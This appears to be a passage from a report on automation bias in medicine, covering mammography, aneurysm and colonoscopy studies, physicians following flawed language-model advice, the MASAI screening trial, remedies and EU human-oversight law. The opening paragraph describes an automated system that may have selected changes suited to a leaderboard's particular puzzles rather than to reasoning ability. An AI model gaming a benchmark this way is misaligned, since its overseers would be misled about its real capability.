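The leaderboard is a proxy for reasoning ability. The system checked it after every round, and with enough rounds it could start to select changes that suit the leaderboard's particular puzzles. The last improvement, from 0.85 to 0.86, may also be partly luck. The researchers found that by the second round, random variation between training runs had made small gains in the development score unreliable, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

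## What doctors do when the software is wrong

Companies often respond to criticism of their software by saying that a person makes the final decision. UnitedHealth said this about its risk score, but doctors corrected little of the score's bias. Workday says the same about its hiring software. This defence depends on the person noticing when the software is wrong. Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine's advice, is a reason to doubt that they will. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine.

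Suppose a program fails to mark a small tumour on a mammogram, and the radiologist does not report it either. She may not have looked at that part of the image because the program had marked nothing there. She may have noticed something odd but decided that the program was probably right. Or she may have relied on the program for so long that she can no longer recognise such a tumour. A reminder to search the whole image might help if she had not looked, but it would not help if she can no longer recognise the tumour.

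### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system that did not actually exist. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

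| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 100% when the software was right and 0% when it was wrong. One who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same in both cases, provided the two sets of images were equally hard. The very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions best, but still got more than half of those images wrong.

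The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they reflect both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

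Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time both with and without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

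The tendency to defer may not be specific to machines. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Where the readers looked

An eye-tracking study helps to distinguish doctors who don't look at a cancer from those who look but defer to the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers from British breast screening examined 60 mammograms without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The tool missed 14 cancers in the set.

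The readers' median sensitivity for those 14 cancers was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. With the tool, their gaze also paused less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47) and more briefly (an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). Multiplying the rate by the duration gives a drop of about 10% in the share of time their gaze rested on a spot.

That change seems too small to explain a 45% drop in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Others may have skipped the region containing the cancer, which averages might not reveal, so the study cannot show how much each cause contributed. The readers also always worked without the tool first, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set with many AI errors.

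False marks did not do the same harm. On images where the tool marked healthy tissue, the readers' specificity was 39% with the tool and 21% without it. Chen and colleagues therefore advise vendors to prioritise reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss a false mark but have nothing to assess when the tool leaves a cancer unmarked. However, images with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for images with none. Staff can also learn to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, as with sepsis alerts.

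### Trained physicians and a language model

A radiologist can check the software's mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A language model's fluent explanation may make that reasoning seem unnecessary. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial to measure how far physicians would follow a language model's diagnostic advice when it was wrong.

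The 44 physicians in the study had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations contained no errors, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the other group's six.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The others could not have been misled by advice they never opened, so the harm to those who read it was probably greater than the average difference between the groups.

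The course clearly did not make these physicians immune. It may still have helped, because the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

### Cognitive surrender

The physicians in these experiments may have followed wrong advice because they could not easily tell it was wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied reasoning outside medicine, using puzzles whose answers a person can check with a little thought.

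They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Psychologists often call fast intuition System 1 and slow deliberation System 2. Shaw and Nave add System 3, artificial reasoning outside the brain, which can support a person's thinking or replace it. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They tested the idea in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that System 3 now influences decisions as much as the other two do.

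Surrender is more specific than trust. A person who accepts an answer from a usually reliable assistant may be acting sensibly, and would be wrong only as often as the assistant is. She has surrendered if she would have accepted any answer it gave. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to supply wrong answers that the person could have caught.

The puzzles suit this purpose, but they are a limited guide to medicine. A physician has stronger reasons to check an answer than someone solving puzzles, but she is often less likely to succeed, because the evidence is ambiguous and she may not learn the truth for months.

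### Did colonoscopists lose their skill?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who had become used to such a tool performed without it.

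Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
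|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods.

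The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the decline. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the tool to 1,382 after it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

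The last row of the table adds to the doubt. In randomised trials, AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average, yet the doctors here found adenomas less often with AI than before its introduction. The data are consistent with a change in the patients. They also fit the explanation that Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead, that using AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, so that earlier trials compared AI with an artificially poor alternative and overstated its benefit.

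Even if the tool did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes over time were unlikely to matter, because experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in so short a period. But that also makes it hard to believe that three months with the tool eroded those skills. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the tool, which would mean they looked less carefully but could still judge what they saw as well as before. A few weeks' work without AI might reverse that.

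In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a less alarming interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on others, such as making sure the camera reaches every fold of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend periods of routine work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

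In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. The concern is reasonable, particularly for trainees who may never acquire the skill, but so far the evidence that any doctor has lost it by using AI is limited.

### Why a reviewer is not a second safeguard

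Suppose software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a person reviews every case. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lets 20 through, while one who usually defers to the software and catches only 20% lets 40 through. Reviewers can also do harm by overruling the software when it is right, as the last row of the table shows.

| Reviewer | Software errors left | Correct results spoiled | Total errors |
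|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 60% of errors | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Defers and catches 20% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Catches 60%, but overrules 4% of correct results | 20 | 38 | 58 |

A hospital can estimate the benefit of review by testing the reviewer and the software separately and multiplying their error rates, but only if the two fail independently. In the eye-tracking study, readers working alone missed about 29% of the cancers that the tool had missed, so this method would predict the same rate with the tool on the screen. Readers who saw the tool's output missed about 61%, because the software's error had changed what they did.

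There is evidence for the possibility in the table's last row. Medical Economics describes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

A hospital is unlikely to notice from its ordinary records that a doctor is reviewing the software's results poorly. The reviewer who catches 60% of the errors changes 30 results and agrees with the software in 97% of cases, while the one who defers to it changes 10 and agrees in 99%. A manager who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore trust the software more when the reviewer caught fewer of its errors.

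### Testing the remedies

Software could show users how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. About half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a green, amber or red light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

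This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, though the trial did not test the two cues separately. The case rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families, not ChatGPT's confidence in itself, so it gave the physicians a second opinion about which recommendations were wrong. Other models may well spot an error that a researcher has planted, but they would be less useful against an error they would have made themselves, and might then show a green light beside it.

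Explanations have a weaker record. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that showing the reasons for a recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes raise trust in wrong advice. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that software often computes an explanation after the prediction, as an approximation, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. An explanation can therefore persuade doctors without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations would be more useful if they made answers quicker to check, since people defer more when checking is difficult.

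A hospital could also make doctors record their own judgement before they see the software's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the recommendation came with an explanation from a language model.

Asking for the doctor's judgement first protects her independence, but it may make her slower to accept good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had fixed on their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test this. If the researchers were right, asking for a judgement first could make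 the problem worse when the software is right and the doctor is wrong.

The remaining proposal is to plant known errors among real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. All the experiments with deliberately wrong advice used this method, so it can measure over-reliance. It would also solve a problem with Sánchez's own suggestion that hospitals monitor how often doctors overrule the software. If that rate falls from 3% to 1%, the software may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. A hospital that had planted 50 errors could tell whether doctors were still checking by counting how many they caught.

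There is little evidence on whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful. One discouraging result comes from *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), in which an AI system told physicians that some fictitious patients were highly sensitive to a treatment and others were not. The physicians then treated a series of patients and received feedback showing that all were equally sensitive. The paper reports that they struggled to learn from this evidence. Telling reviewers afterwards that they missed a planted error may therefore not be enough to make them more careful. A hospital would also have to make sure that no planted error affected a patient's treatment.

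### The breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. It tested the whole screening process instead of the software or the radiologists alone.

AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a study that compared breast screening with and without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software highlighted suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and they did 44% fewer readings with AI.

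A programme can find more cancers at screening and still miss just as many dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. These cancers reveal errors that both the software and the radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January.

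| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% cut in interval cancers in AusDoc's headline could easily be due to chance. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did. The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it did not extend to cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

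This result is compatible with strong automation bias. Suppose radiologists find 74 of every 100 cancers on their own. With the software, they find 90% of the cancers it marks but, as in the eye-tracking study, only 39% of those it misses. The last column shows what would happen if they still found 71% of the unmarked cancers, as the readers in that study did without help.

| Cancers the software marks | Found by radiologists who defer | Found by radiologists who do not |
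|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 | 82 | 87 |
| 60 of 100 | 70 | 82 |

Radiologists who defer to the software find more cancers than they would alone if it is good, and fewer if it is poor. A hospital therefore cannot take the MASAI result as evidence that human review will make up for another product's weaknesses.

The trial covered one country's programme and one AI system, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. It also does not show how radiologists will perform after many years of using AI. But it followed women long enough to count the cancers the whole process had missed, which none of the laboratory experiments could do.

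### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

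Awareness of this tendency is a modest standard, because flawed recommendations still misled the physicians who had every opportunity to learn about it in a 20-hour course on AI. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could meet its wording without measuring whether the oversight works.

Sánchez points out that doctors may also be legally liable, whether for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. He cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which the use of AI may have been a factor. The report advises doctors who accept or reject a recommendation to record a reason other than the fact that the software produced it. Such records would also let a hospital see how often its doctors disagree with the software, and why.

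Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.
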